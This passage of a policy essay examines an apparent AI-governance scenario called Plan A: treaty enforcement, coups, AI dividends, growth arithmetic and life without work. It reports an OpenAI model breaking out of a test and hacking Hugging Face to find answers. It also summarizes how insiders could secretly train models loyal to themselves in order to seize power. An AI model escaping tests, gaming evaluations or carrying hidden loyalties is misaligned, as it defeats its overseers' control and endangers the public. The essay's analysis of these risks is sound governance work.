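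The critic argues that treaties normally replace this kind of contest with rules, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to, and asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Nuclear deterrence also has the advantage that radar can detect a launch, whereas the warning of an AI disaster would come from a panel of experts who might well disagree. In reply, one author says that the team debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and thinks that muddling through with full transparency is still better than the present situation.

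The threat of destroying each other's data centres probably deters large, obvious violations, but it is too drastic a response to small ones. If retaliation would cost a country 1,000 units of wealth and a breach costs it 10, it will put up with the breach. A hundred such breaches would cost it as much as retaliating, even though no single breach would be worth retaliating against.

A reader in the same discussion imagines how this might happen. An Indian company publishes a vague paper on making its AI smoother to use, and academics notice that the model also seems smarter. The American regulator has 200 employees, 50 of whom joined because they worry about an ocean data centre's effects on fish. By the time it raises the matter with India, other companies have copied the technique. No catastrophe has occurred, so nobody wants a diplomatic crisis. The reader concludes that regulators could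 at most halve the pace of algorithmic progress, and prefers dismantling the factories that make advanced chips, because governments can find and count physical objects. A *Plan A* co-author replies that this might be as good as the plan or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would then be more dangerous because nobody else would have much computing power.

Competent AI assistants could help the regulator work faster. But much depends on the regulator, since Romeo Dean, who also co-wrote the plan, has reportedly conceded that transparency alone will not slow research enough.

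Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when hundreds of officials coordinated constantly although the two countries distrusted and spied on each other. The comparison makes daily cooperation between rivals more believable, but it is less reassuring about how long that cooperation would last. The alliance held for about four years against an enemy both sides could see and fell apart soon after victory, whereas *Plan A* needs eleven years. *Plan A* does expect the deal to decay eventually, which is why it aims to use the time quickly.

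### Why leave the companies private?

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement points out a missing possibility. If politicians become convinced that AI companies are building something more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and voters already dislike those companies, the government might nationalize them. The reader argues that nationalization is a simpler campaign promise than a treaty and that the Defense Production Act already allows it.

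The legal claim is too strong. The act lets a president prioritize government orders and allocate supplies, which is much less than taking ownership. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills because Congress had not authorized it. But Congress could authorize a seizure, and might well do so if it were frightened enough to accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

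Nationalization would not necessarily end the deal with China, since inspectors can visit a government laboratory as easily as a private one, but it would damage the third principle. The plan relies on dozens of competing companies to prevent anyone from controlling all the best AI, and a single national project would give the president that control. Kokotajlo opposes such a monopoly whether a company or a government holds it. His objection is a reason not to nationalize the companies, but it doesn't explain why a government would refrain from doing so.

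The same difficulty applies to other safeguards. A commenter on the critic's essay argues that any plan for spreading power could be altered so that the people carrying it out keep the power, with everything else unchanged. The negotiating governments would prefer the altered version. Privacy is an example. According to the essay, the plan lets AI services that keep no record of what users ask run on the equivalent of at most 100,000 H100s, a common AI chip. A further 100 million may run with partial privacy guarantees, and 100 billion with none. If the world used all of these allowances, about a millionth of its AI computing would be fully private. The two governments could abolish even that without changing the rest of the deal.

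The author replies that the plan would still work with far more private computing, and that surveillance would be worse under nearly all the alternatives. The author also considers a group of governments that includes some real democracies much less bad than a single global dictator. These comparisons favour *Plan A* over an unregulated race, but they don't show that the promised privacy would survive, and people living under the deal would have few ways to defend that privacy.

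### When rulers no longer need the people

Citizens might lose influence even if nobody tries to take it from them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that institutions stay responsive to people partly because of elections and consumer choice, and partly because they need people to function. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has reasons to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI does their work, those reasons weaken, even if elections continue.

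Each step can look sensible. A ministry that lets AI draft its rules works faster than one that doesn't, and a company that keeps slower humans in charge loses customers. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the effects to spread between institutions. For instance, companies that earn money from AI can pay for favourable laws, while AI-made media influence what voters ask for. None of this requires malice or an AI that disobeys its owner.

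In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil to explain how it could change rulers' incentives. A government that lives on oil revenue can neglect its citizens because it does not need their taxes. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies that live on AI will have even less reason to invest in people. *Plan A* illustrates the problem, since 8% of Americans are employed in its 2037 and a general strike would stop very little.

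The evidence from oil is less discouraging than the analogy suggests. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over long periods and did not find that growing dependence on oil and minerals made them more authoritarian. Other political scientists disagree, and no oil state has been able to replace its army and civil service with machines. Still, Norway's example suggests that strong institutions help if they are in place before the money arrives, which is an argument for *Plan A*'s slower schedule.

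The plan's main protection is competition. Kokotajlo expects AI to become an ordinary product made by many companies, with disclosure rules that he compares to food ingredient labels. Large companies could then no longer use AI to manipulate elections. This protects citizens from a single dominant company better than it protects them from their own government, which regulates all the companies.

One reader of the scenario asks, "Did disempowerment already happen in 2031?" By then people still hold every office, but they rely on AI to understand their choices. The handover in 2040 is at least a public decision about specific powers, and people could refuse it. They have no such opportunity in the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

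### Coups without soldiers

Power can also change hands suddenly. Someone who wants to seize a government has always needed many others to help, and soldiers and officials sometimes refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove the need for their help. A head of state could replace reluctant officers with AI systems that obey only the head of state. An insider at an AI company could secretly train models to serve the insider and then sell them to the army. A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan and carry out a takeover.

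Kokotajlo has a similar worry. He says a president cannot become dictator by threatening to bomb American cities, but superintelligence would be useful in domestic politics as well as in war. He concludes that many Americans should want a deal. But the domestic power superintelligence offers also gives an ambitious president a reason to avoid a deal, and the story simply assumes that the president is not like this.

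The danger is serious for Amodei's coalition, which aims to give a few governments and companies a decisive advantage. *Plan A* deals with it more directly. Publishing how companies train their models makes secret loyalties harder to hide, and broad diffusion makes exclusive access less likely. The AI that controls the missiles after 2040 is supposed to refuse orders that a conscientious officer would refuse today.

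Such an AI would have to recognize a coup. Two candidates might both claim to have won a presidential election and each order the armed forces to stop the other, or a president might postpone voting in three states after a flood. Whether the AI obeys or refuses, it may be helping to overthrow the constitution. Questions like these have divided supreme courts, and aligned values would not settle them unless people had first agreed on whose interpretation of the law should prevail. The line between ordinary policy and the sovereignty layer is therefore less clear than Alexander's example of an unprovoked nuclear launch suggests.

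Another reader asks why the handover has to happen so quickly if the world is in such good order by 2038. Alexander answers that the remaining dangers, such as nuclear war and a collapse of the deal, come from people. The plan slows AI down at first because nobody can trust it yet, but later gives it control of the missiles because nobody can trust governments with them for much longer. This is consistent only if researchers can tell by 2040 whether an AI really has the values it appears to have. Unlike most mistakes about chatbots, a mistake about this system might be impossible to correct, because the system could overrule every government.

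### Where would the political will come from?

Even ideal institutions need somebody to set them up. For the 2030s, the AI Futures Project relies on AI advisers. Alexander describes voters, politicians and journalists consulting trustworthy forecasting systems, which can show convincingly that a policy will work and that the alternative is mass poverty or worse. This is supposed to make an otherwise slow political system capable of large reforms.

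According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as whether a party will win the next election. But policy advice requires conditional forecasts, which are predictions of what will happen if a government does something, and Alexander lists these among the remaining challenges. They are hard to check because nobody sees what would have happened if the government had chosen differently. An adviser with an excellent record on elections might therefore have no comparable record on tax reform.

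People would also have to believe the advice. One reader suggests that if each party has its own AI, persuasion may still be a problem, with AIs trying to convince other AIs. And better advice does not help against a leader who already understands the consequences and benefits from them.

The larger problem is that the advisers transform politics in the 2030s, but the president has to propose the deal by 2029. The team relies mainly on a crisis to prompt that decision. Alexander cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in crises and that the future belongs to whoever has a plausible plan ready. The plan's supporters have some access to power, since Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios. But one reader expects the announcement of *Plan A* to cause a stock market crash 30–50% as large as the one that would follow if governments dismantled the whole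 chip industry. The reader who raised nationalization adds that most politicians see AI and China as two separate issues, and that a candidate would find the idea of superintelligence absurd.

So far, the response to recent incidents supports the doubters. In the summary of his 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo's main example of weak human control is an OpenAI model that broke out of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face, looking for the answers. Such warnings have since led companies to make promises, but they have not led to a treaty or new limits on what companies may build.

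On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that falls far short of either route.

Amodei's route would require an alliance of governments with a common policy on chips, defence and sharing the benefits. *Plan A* would require binding limits, published research and foreign inspectors. A voluntary agreement between one government and a group of companies provides neither an alliance nor binding limits.

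The accord is closer to the early stage of a more gradual approach that Kokotajlo now favours. He thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Since Chinese developers build largely on American progress, he expects slower American research to slow China too. His suggestions include protecting whistleblowers, tracking chips and requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research. Unlike the accord, such rules would legally bind the companies.

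## Who gets the wealth?

By 2037 in *Plan A*, 92% of Americans have no job. They need a source of income other than wages, and their government can no longer rely on taxing wages. If AI and robots do most of the work, most of the money goes to whoever owns the chips, robots, companies and land, unless a government arranges otherwise.

### Who pays, who owns and who receives

*Plan A* pays a citizen's dividend out of fees for permits to run AI chips and robots. OpenAI's policy paper "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age" (2026) proposes a public wealth fund to give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. Altman's essay "Moore's Law for Everything" (2021) proposes taxing large companies and landowners to pay every adult, and he has since suggested giving everyone a share of computing power. The economist Yanis Varoufakis (2024) would make Big Tech companies issue new shares to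 a public trust, because taxpayers and users helped build the technology and have received no dividend for it.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who owns the machines or shares | Who receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen's dividend (*Plan A*) | Companies that buy permits | The companies | American adults |
| Public wealth fund (OpenAI) | Whoever supplies the fund's first assets | The state, for its citizens | Every citizen |
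| Equity and land tax (Altman) | Large companies in shares, landowners in cash | Citizens, to a growing extent | American adults |
| Universal basic compute (Altman) | Data centre owners, or taxpayers | Data centre owners | Everyone |
| Universal basic dividend (Varoufakis) | Big Tech's existing shareholders | A public trust | Everyone |

Permits raise money only if they are scarce, and in *Plan A* they are scarce because governments limit robot production and AI progress. A company will pay up to what one more robot would earn, after other costs, for a permit to run it. If governments loosened the limit, companies would run more robots but pay less for each permit. Every voter would therefore have a financial interest in where the limit is set, and the limit that raises the most money might not be safe.

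A public wealth fund must first acquire shares. If the government borrows $1 trillion at 4% interest and buys shares that return 10%, the fund gains $60 billion a year after interest, or about $220 for each American adult. For citizens to receive much more than that, the government must buy far more shares, or owners must give up shares for less than they are worth.

Altman's 2021 plan would tax companies above a certain size each year in shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners at 2.5% of the value of their land. If citizens kept all the shares they received, they would own 22% of those companies after ten years and half after 28. If they sold them, ownership could become concentrated again. The host of *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*, a webinar published by the research organisation GovAI, describes the problem behind the plan as AI pushing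 the price of many kinds of labour towards zero.

At the time, American companies were worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion, and Altman assumed that both would double within a decade. The tax would then raise $4 trillion a year, or $16,000 for each of 250 million adults. He gives a lower figure, $13,500, because the tax reduces the value of the companies and land it taxes. For example, a plot that earns $5,000 a year in rent sells for $100,000 if buyers want a 5% return. If they also owe 2.5% of the price in tax each year, they will pay only about $66,700. The current owner, whether a speculator or a retired teacher, bears that loss at once.

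Under universal basic compute, people would get a share of an AI system's capacity, which they could use, sell or give away. Many would presumably sell it, which would make the scheme a cash payment that depends on the price of computing. If everyone got a fixed amount of capacity and the price halved every year, the payment would lose 97% of its value in five years. To avoid this, the amount would have to grow with total capacity. *Plan A* ties its dividend to the production of computing power for a similar reason.

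*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, evaluates eleven policies for managing the disruption. The criteria are welfare and resilience, people's agency and democratic power, durability across different economic futures, and feasibility. These aims can conflict. For example, a monthly cheque protects someone's standard of living but gives them no say over the company whose profits pay for it. Researchers from Google and Google DeepMind started the institute, which says its essays should not be read as Google's official view.

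A Google DeepMind research paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, used an automated system of several agents to assess 24 measures. It recommends building policy around a negative income tax, under which the state pays people with low earnings and reduces the payment as they earn more. Suppose the payment starts at $20,000 and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned. Someone who earns $10,000 receives $15,000, and someone who earns $40,000 receives nothing. The scheme stays fairly cheap if AI takes few jobs, but if AI takes nearly all of them, almost everyone receives the full payment, much like a citizen's dividend. This flexibility is a strong reason to prefer the scheme while nobody knows how many jobs will disappear, regardless of what the automated assessment found.

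### Could America pay everyone a million dollars?

Accounts of *Plan A*'s dividend differ. Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab* reports that it starts at $45,000 per person in 2032 and reaches $1 million by 2035. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that it starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. His figures allow for what he calls extreme deflation.

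The United States has about 270 million adults and produced roughly $31 trillion of goods and services in 2025. Paying each adult $45,000 would cost about $12 trillion a year, two fifths of that output and more than total federal spending today. Paying each adult $1 million would cost $270 trillion, nearly nine times 2025 output, and paying each $1.6 million would cost $432 trillion, about 14 times that output.

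The dividend is therefore impossible without extraordinary growth. Suppose the economy grows at an ordinary 3% a year until 2032, when it reaches $38 trillion. The table shows how fast it would then have to grow for everyone to receive $1 million in 2035.

| Share of output paid as dividend in 2035 | Output needed | Growth needed each year, 2032–35 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $270 trillion | 92% |
| 50% | $540 trillion | 142% |
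| 25% | $1,080 trillion | 205% |

Alexander's version would need even faster growth, because its final payment is higher and there is one year less to reach it. If half of output went to the dividend, the economy would have to grow by about 370% a year from 2033.

But growth in *Plan A* takes off earlier than this calculation assumes. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes a footnote from the scenario in which world output grows "roughly 200x orders of magnitude" during the 2030s. The reader rightly suspects a typo, since the same footnote later has the average person's wealth rising about 200-fold. A 200-fold increase over ten years is growth of 70% a year. If the United States grew at that rate from 2030, its output would be about $510 trillion in 2035. The $1 million dividend would take 53% of this, and Alexander's $1.6 million would take 85%. The smaller dividend is therefore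 compatible with the plan's growth, though the government would have to collect more than half of the country's output. The larger one is compatible only if much of the decade's growth comes early.

The assumed growth is harder to believe than the assumed division of wealth. An economy that grows by 70% a year needs its stock of machines, buildings and power stations to grow at about the same rate, unless it learns to produce more with each one. The American stock is worth about three years of output, so at that ratio the country would have to invest 210% of its output every year, which is impossible. To grow by 70% while people consume half of output, it would need machines and buildings that produce goods worth their own cost in less than nine months. Recipients of such a large dividend would also have to invest part of it, because growth would slow if they spent it all.

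AI that only thinks could not produce this growth. According to Webull, by 2033 in the scenario, 60 million AI agents work around the clock at 20 times human speed, equivalent to at least 1.2 billion office workers. But if thinking makes up 60% of the work in an economy and becomes instantaneous, output rises only 2.5-fold under the bottleneck formula. The remaining growth has to come from robots that build factories and more robots.

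Economists who take transformative AI seriously use much lower numbers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models the American economy up to 2030. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and growth rises to 15% a year. Workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

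If growth stayed at 15% until 2035, American output would reach about $72 trillion. A dividend of $1 million per adult would cost nearly four times that, but a fifth of the output would pay every adult about $53,000 a year. A generous dividend is therefore possible without *Plan A*'s growth rates, provided the government can collect an extra fifth of national output and still pay for everything else.

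### What should a government tax?

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue that the best tax changes as AI takes over more of the economy. When AI first displaces workers, the government can tax consumption, since even people who live entirely on investments have to buy things. Later, autonomous AI systems might produce most economic value and use a growing share of resources, for instance to build more data centres. Human consumption would then be a small part of the economy, so the government would have to tax the AI systems directly.

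Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting fish, where catching too many this year leaves too few to breed for the next. In an economy that grows by 70% a year, a dollar left invested in 2033 could be worth about $14 in 2038. A patient society might therefore tax very little at first and pay much larger dividends later. In their model, the right tax rate depends on how heavily people discount the future. But someone who loses a job in 2033 needs to pay rent that year. *Plan A* starts paying early, which sacrifices some later growth but seems right if the alternative is leaving people without an income.

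A tax on companies can also drive them away, particularly if only one country has it. *Plan A* makes it difficult for companies to leave because inspectors know where nearly all the chips are and the main governments coordinate their rules. A country that introduced the dividend without the treaty would not have that advantage.

### Americans and everyone else

The dividend goes to American adults, and the treaty promises other countries a share of the wealth. Alexander says this share isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI, but calls it "a nice gesture".

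Treating shared wealth as a gesture undervalues what other countries have to offer. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and any country could refuse inspectors or shelter a secret project. The treaty needs these countries' cooperation, so they could reasonably demand a fixed payment in exchange. A gesture is also easier to withdraw than a contractual share.

In the early 2030s, limited world output is a serious obstacle to equal treatment. Paying $45,000 to each of the world's nearly six billion adults would cost more than twice the world's output in 2025. After the 200-fold growth that the AI Futures Project predicts, however, paying every adult $1 million would take only about a quarter of world output. A large gap between Americans and everyone else by 2040 would therefore be a political choice.

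The footnote's 200-fold rise in personal wealth is an average, so it would be just as large if all the gains went to one country. Readers can't tell from it whether a farmer in Malawi would become rich.

Korinek, in slides on the Bank of England's website, calls the distribution of income between countries the most severe part of the problem. Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, argues for a global dividend system. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* describes other reasons for governments to share. A United Nations advisory body wants to support development and self-determination, while officials in the Trump administration have stressed the need to counter adversaries' influence in emerging markets. Sharing meant to counter adversaries might stop once a country no longer mattered in the rivalry. In *Plan A*, the United States and China end their race by treaty,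 which removes much of the motive for this kind of sharing.

### What stays scarce when goods are cheap

Suppose a town has ten beach houses and a hundred families who want one. If every family receives an extra $1 million a year, the richest ten still get the houses, but they pay much more for them. Landlords collect part of everyone else's dividend. Altman's land tax would recover some of this money, so the tax would be more useful in a world of abundance than it is now. AI could make more places attractive by building better transport or new coastal towns, but there would still be too few of the best houses for everyone who wants one.

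Status is limited by definition, since only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth. Doubling everyone's income would not change anyone's rank. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things whose value to their owner depends on how they compare with what other people have.

Human attention is scarce in a different way, because an hour of one person's undivided attention takes an hour of that person's time. On average, people therefore cannot receive more of it than they give. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discuss one candidate for what would remain scarce after AGI, the "relational sector", where the human relationship is part of what the customer wants. Korinek's slides list human connection, human identity in sport and the arts, and religious practice among the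 things that may remain human.

Today a human violin teacher with an income of $50,000 might charge $50 for an hour's lesson. If the teacher received a dividend of $1 million, $50 would no longer make a lesson worth giving, but $1,000 might. A pupil whose income had also risen from $50,000 to $1 million could still afford at most a thousand lessons a year, the same as before, although both could buy far more medicine, machines and entertainment.

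For the same reason, a dividend tied to computing power can mislead. A payment that buys 64 times as much computing as it did two years earlier may buy only slightly more housing in a popular city. Authors who promise abundance would be clearer if they said how much of each important thing a typical person could have.

### What markets can settle

Krier's AI assistants could bargain over scarce goods, and trade would often help. A family that wants quiet could swap its city flat for a house whose owner misses the city. Two results in economics, the welfare theorems, describe how far trade can go.

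The first theorem is about ideal markets, where nobody has the power to set prices and no trade affects bystanders. Such a market leads to an *efficient* outcome, meaning nobody can become better off without making someone else worse off. An efficient outcome can still be extremely unequal. If Ann has 99 loaves and Ben has one, and both want more bread, the division is efficient because Ben can gain only if Ann loses.

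The second theorem shows that, under further conditions, an ideal market can reach any efficient outcome if a government first redistributes what people own. This supports combining dividends with free trade, because the government could give Ben 40 loaves and then leave the two of them to bargain. But neither the theorem nor better negotiators would settle whether Ben should get 40 loaves or ten.

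The theorem also assumes that there are no large economies of scale, in which each additional unit costs much less than the first. This assumption is also doubtful for AI. Training a leading model is very expensive, but running another copy costs comparatively little, so a few large companies may dominate the market and set prices.

Standard proofs that such a market has a stable set of prices often assume that everyone starts with enough to survive. For most people today, the ability to work is a large part of what they start with. If AI makes that ability nearly worthless, people without savings no longer meet the assumption, and the market can't serve them until wealth is redistributed.

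### Would the payments last?

Even a large and fair dividend could stop, as Drago and Laine's comparison with oil states suggests. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank proposals by how much control they give citizens over the machines that generate the income.

Of the three arrangements, a basic income gives citizens the least control over the wealth. They can elect politicians who can tax companies, but the payments stop if the companies leave or the politicians change their minds. The dividend in *Plan A* works this way. With a public wealth fund, the state is a shareholder, so it receives dividends wherever a company moves and can vote at its meetings. Under what Trammell and Ho call universal basic capital, citizens own the shares themselves.

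In the most extreme option on Trammell and Ho's list, each citizen would own physical equipment with a switch that could shut it down or even destroy it. People could then stop production as workers do in a strike. Trammell and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish and carries immense risks, and they use it mainly to show what tangible control would involve. A criminal or a foreign army could try to seize the switches, and a ruler could build new robots without switches.

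Owning shares is a more practical safeguard, but only if people keep them. In the early 1990s, Russia gave citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many quickly sold their vouchers for little money, and ownership of Russian industry soon became highly concentrated. Trammell and Ho note that a scheme could restrict sales. Courts would still have to protect the shares, though, and a government willing to cancel a dividend might also confiscate the shares.

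Trammell and Ho counter the pessimists by pointing out that nearly every developed country supports people whose work has little market value, including the elderly and disabled. No law of nature prevents this from continuing. The example is encouraging but not quite equivalent, because retired people vote and most of them worked for decades. The workers who pay for their pensions also expect to need pensions themselves, while the owners of a robot economy might never expect to need the dividend they fund.

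Alaska and Norway have faced less extreme versions of this problem. Alaska amended its constitution in 1976 to create a fund from its oil wealth. The fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, but politicians now regularly fight over it. Since 2018, the state has drawn on the fund to pay for more than half of its government operations. In 2025, each resident received $1,000, the lowest amount ever after adjusting for inflation. Recipients could vote and most adults had other income, yet politicians still found it easier to take money from the dividend than from elsewhere.

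Norway, whose democracy survived its oil wealth, spends the income from its oil fund on public services. Its governments follow a guideline of withdrawing about 3% of the fund's value a year so that it can last. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals and pay its taxes, so its example is less relevant to a society with almost no employment.

A country could also set up its scheme while people still have bargaining power. *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (Mills, 2025) proposes passing a law now that would tax corporate equity once an index of job disruption triggered it. The tax would be similar to the one Altman suggested in 2021. Legislators who doubt that AI will disrupt jobs could still support the law, since it would cost companies nothing if the jobs stayed. But companies would have a strong reason to dispute the index, so an independent body would have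 to calculate it.

Some politicians have taken up the idea of a dividend. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) describes a plan by Bores, a Democratic candidate for Congress in New York, to pay Americans directly if AI greatly raises productivity and concentrates wealth. At the time, political groups funded by the AI industry were spending heavily to defeat him.

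## Would people live well without needing to work?

A dividend can replace a wage, but a job also gives people a routine, colleagues, respect and the knowledge that somebody relies on them. In *Plan A*, 92% of Americans have to find these things elsewhere by 2037 or do without them. Surveys and experiments can help predict how they would feel and spend their time. Whether they would live well also depends on what makes a life good, which philosophers disagree about.

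### Three theories of a good life

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of well-being (what makes a life go well for the person living it) into three groups. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and the absence of suffering count. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well if the person gets what they want. Objective list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The list usually includes knowledge, friendship, achievement and pleasure.

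In one imagined society, nearly everyone lives like Mia. She has a large dividend and an AI that makes films, games and conversation for her alone. It tracks which jokes she likes and when she is tiring of a character, so she is never bored. She has not finished anything difficult in ten years, and nobody would be worse off if she stayed in bed. In a second society, equally rich, nearly everyone lives like Ruth, who coaches a children's swimming team, plays the cello badly and finds many of her evenings frustrating.

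A hedonist prefers Mia's society, provided that its people really do feel better. On an objective list theory, Ruth's society is much better, because Mia's has plenty of pleasure and almost nothing else on the list. On a desire theory, the answer depends on what Mia wants. If she wants only entertainment, her life is going perfectly. But suppose she once wanted to be a doctor and lost that desire after ten years of perfect entertainment. The simplest desire theory still counts her life as a success, because she has everything she now wants, even if that is partly because she wants less. Many desire theorists therefore count only what a person would want if well informed, and a well-informed Mia might want Ruth's life.

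The three theories give different answers here, even though the facts about Mia are not in dispute. A scenario that describes people in 2040 only as happy gives a hedonist most of the information needed to judge whether they live well, but it leaves out information that the other two theories require.

The best-known argument against hedonism comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, and thought that most would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to suppose that they were already in such a machine and could leave for their real lives. Roughly half preferred to stay. Some of the reluctance to plug in may therefore come from attachment to the life one already has. Mia's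 case also differs from the machine because she is not deceived about anything. Her life lacks effort and usefulness, which Bostrom thinks advanced AI would put in doubt for everyone.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom distinguishes two ways AI could make people redundant. In shallow redundancy, people's paid work is no longer needed, but they still have reasons to exercise, study and bring up their own children. In deep redundancy, machines do those things better too. Hammerton (2024), reviewing *Deep Utopia*, cites two of the book's examples: tiny robots that keep a sleeping body fit, and brain editing that installs knowledge without study. Bostrom extends the idea to parenting. If a robot were more patient and perceptive than any parent, a mother who insisted on doing everything herself might be giving her child worse care.

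On his website, Bostrom calls this condition "post-instrumental", because no practical purpose requires human effort. People do most things to get a result. If an easier method gives the same result or a better one, the result is no longer a reason to make the effort. Mature technology would provide an easier method for almost every result, so people would lose their usual reason for most effort.

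The argument doesn't apply when the person's own effort is part of the result. A robot can deliver flowers to a grieving friend, but that isn't the same as bringing them yourself. Much of *Deep Utopia* is a search for such activities, and for pleasures worth having even if they take no effort.

Bostrom proposes a leisure culture as the answer to shallow redundancy. People would learn from childhood to enjoy art, sport, nature, games and conversation. Hammerton finds this part of the book especially persuasive and says that it has historical precedents. Bostrom regards shallow redundancy as a relatively superficial problem, but it is the one people would face in *Plan A*'s 2030s, when most have no job and nobody can yet learn a language such as French by having it installed in their brain.

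Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that Bostrom's answers to deep redundancy depend on how strict a reader is about what counts as cheating. Someone who only wants to feel good can have engineered bliss, far richer and more varied than any drug provides. Someone who finds that contemptible can appreciate art and science with an improved mind. Great insights might eventually run out, but a cup of tea is as good the hundred-thousandth time. Anyone who needs drama and the chance of failure can play games or climb Everest on foot. Bostrom calls this "artificial purpose" because people take on the goal to have something to strive for.

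Some people will still want their efforts to make a difference to somebody. Bostrom suggests that one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb would help someone. Alexander finds this a little gimmicky, and the climber only prevents a harm that the pledge created. Bostrom's last suggestion, ritual, is better because it requires particular people to take part. A robot can't fast on someone's behalf, and if a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can do it.

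Bostrom also considers the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life has to produce something of value in the world. He acknowledges that nobody could meet that condition if all human effort were redundant, but he asks why it isn't enough that people could still love and appreciate what is good. Hammerton objects that the book never explains how to weigh different goods against each other. A reader can therefore accept that life in deep utopia would have more beauty and less meaning than life now without knowing whether it would be better. The objection is fair, and it applies to every scenario that offers pleasure as compensation for lost purpose.

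Sport may be less secure than Bostrom assumes. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines a computer that can predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much they will lift in two years. With engineered bodies, the winner might just be whoever could afford the best one. Perfect prediction would spoil the suspense for spectators, but it would matter less to amateurs, since a woman who knows she will finish a marathon in four hours and ten minutes still has to run it. Alexander's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Bostrom wrote several short stories for the book but set none of them in deep utopia. Alexander isn't sure he could write such a story himself, about people whose lives a reader would recognise as happy and meaningful.

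Bayesian Investor's *deep utopia* (2024) argues that the need for purpose may not be permanent. Some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose (Bostrom mentions this only briefly), and someone who lived for millions of years would probably change their mind about it more than once. This may be true of a very long life, but it doesn't do much to help a 50-year-old accountant who loses her job in 2033.

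### Games, limits on AI and other people

The philosopher John Danaher puts games at the centre of the good society. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that paid work is bad for most people and getting worse, so they should welcome machines that take it over. But he worries that automation would also weaken the link between what people do and what happens in the world, and leave them passive. People could merge with machines to keep up, or they could accept that machines will run the practical side of life and devote themselves to low-stakes activities. Danaher prefers the second option, which he calls the virtual utopia. It includes computer simulations, but also chess, crafts and football.

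He relies on the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but they accept a rule against it because the rule makes the game possible. Games survive deep redundancy because a machine that put the ball in the hole for you would only stop you from playing. They can also provide achievement and friendship, which count as goods on an objective list theory. Unlike nursing, though, they benefit other people only by giving them company and opponents.

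Danaher's low opinion of work doesn't match what most workers report. Collier's Asterisk magazine essay, *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, cites Pew surveys in which about 85% of Americans are somewhat or completely satisfied with their jobs. Danaher could answer that people learn to be satisfied with work because they can't avoid it. If so, their survey answers are also poor evidence of how they would feel once they no longer had to work.

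Bostrom and Danaher mostly ask how people could live well beside machines that surpass them at everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, would rather change what the AI does, and questions whether anyone should build machines to take over everything. In *Fun Theory*, a series of posts from 2008 and 2009, he asks what would keep a very long life worth living. Part of his answer is challenges that keep growing and changing, that have real consequences, and that people meet by their own strength. In a post called "Amputation of Destiny", he objects that the humans in Banks's Culture novels have become minor characters because the Minds do everything important.

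Limiting AI would bring back real stakes, but it would also put people at risk. If an AI that could cure a disease left the work to human doctors, patients would die so that doctors could have a purpose. Limits are much easier to defend when everyone at risk has agreed to them. *Deep Utopia* briefly mentions zones where utopia does not apply, so that a climber who falls there really dies. This is Alexander's favorite idea in the book, and he asks what should happen if the climber changes their mind at the bottom of a crevasse.

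The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks most utopias are far too modest. He compares the difference between a repaired version of today's world and the best possible future to the difference between being asleep and awake. He argues from the best moments people have had, which show that a human brain can reach such states. The brain is small and slow compared with what physics allows, so it would be surprising if nothing better were possible.

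This is a reasonable argument that better experiences could exist, but a weaker one that a whole life could consist of them. Some of the best moments are powerful because of what came before, such as the birth of a healthy child after a frightening pregnancy. Carlsmith also concedes that people may be unable to value anything much deeper than they do now. His best futures also involve greatly enhanced minds, so they have little relevance to the 2030s.

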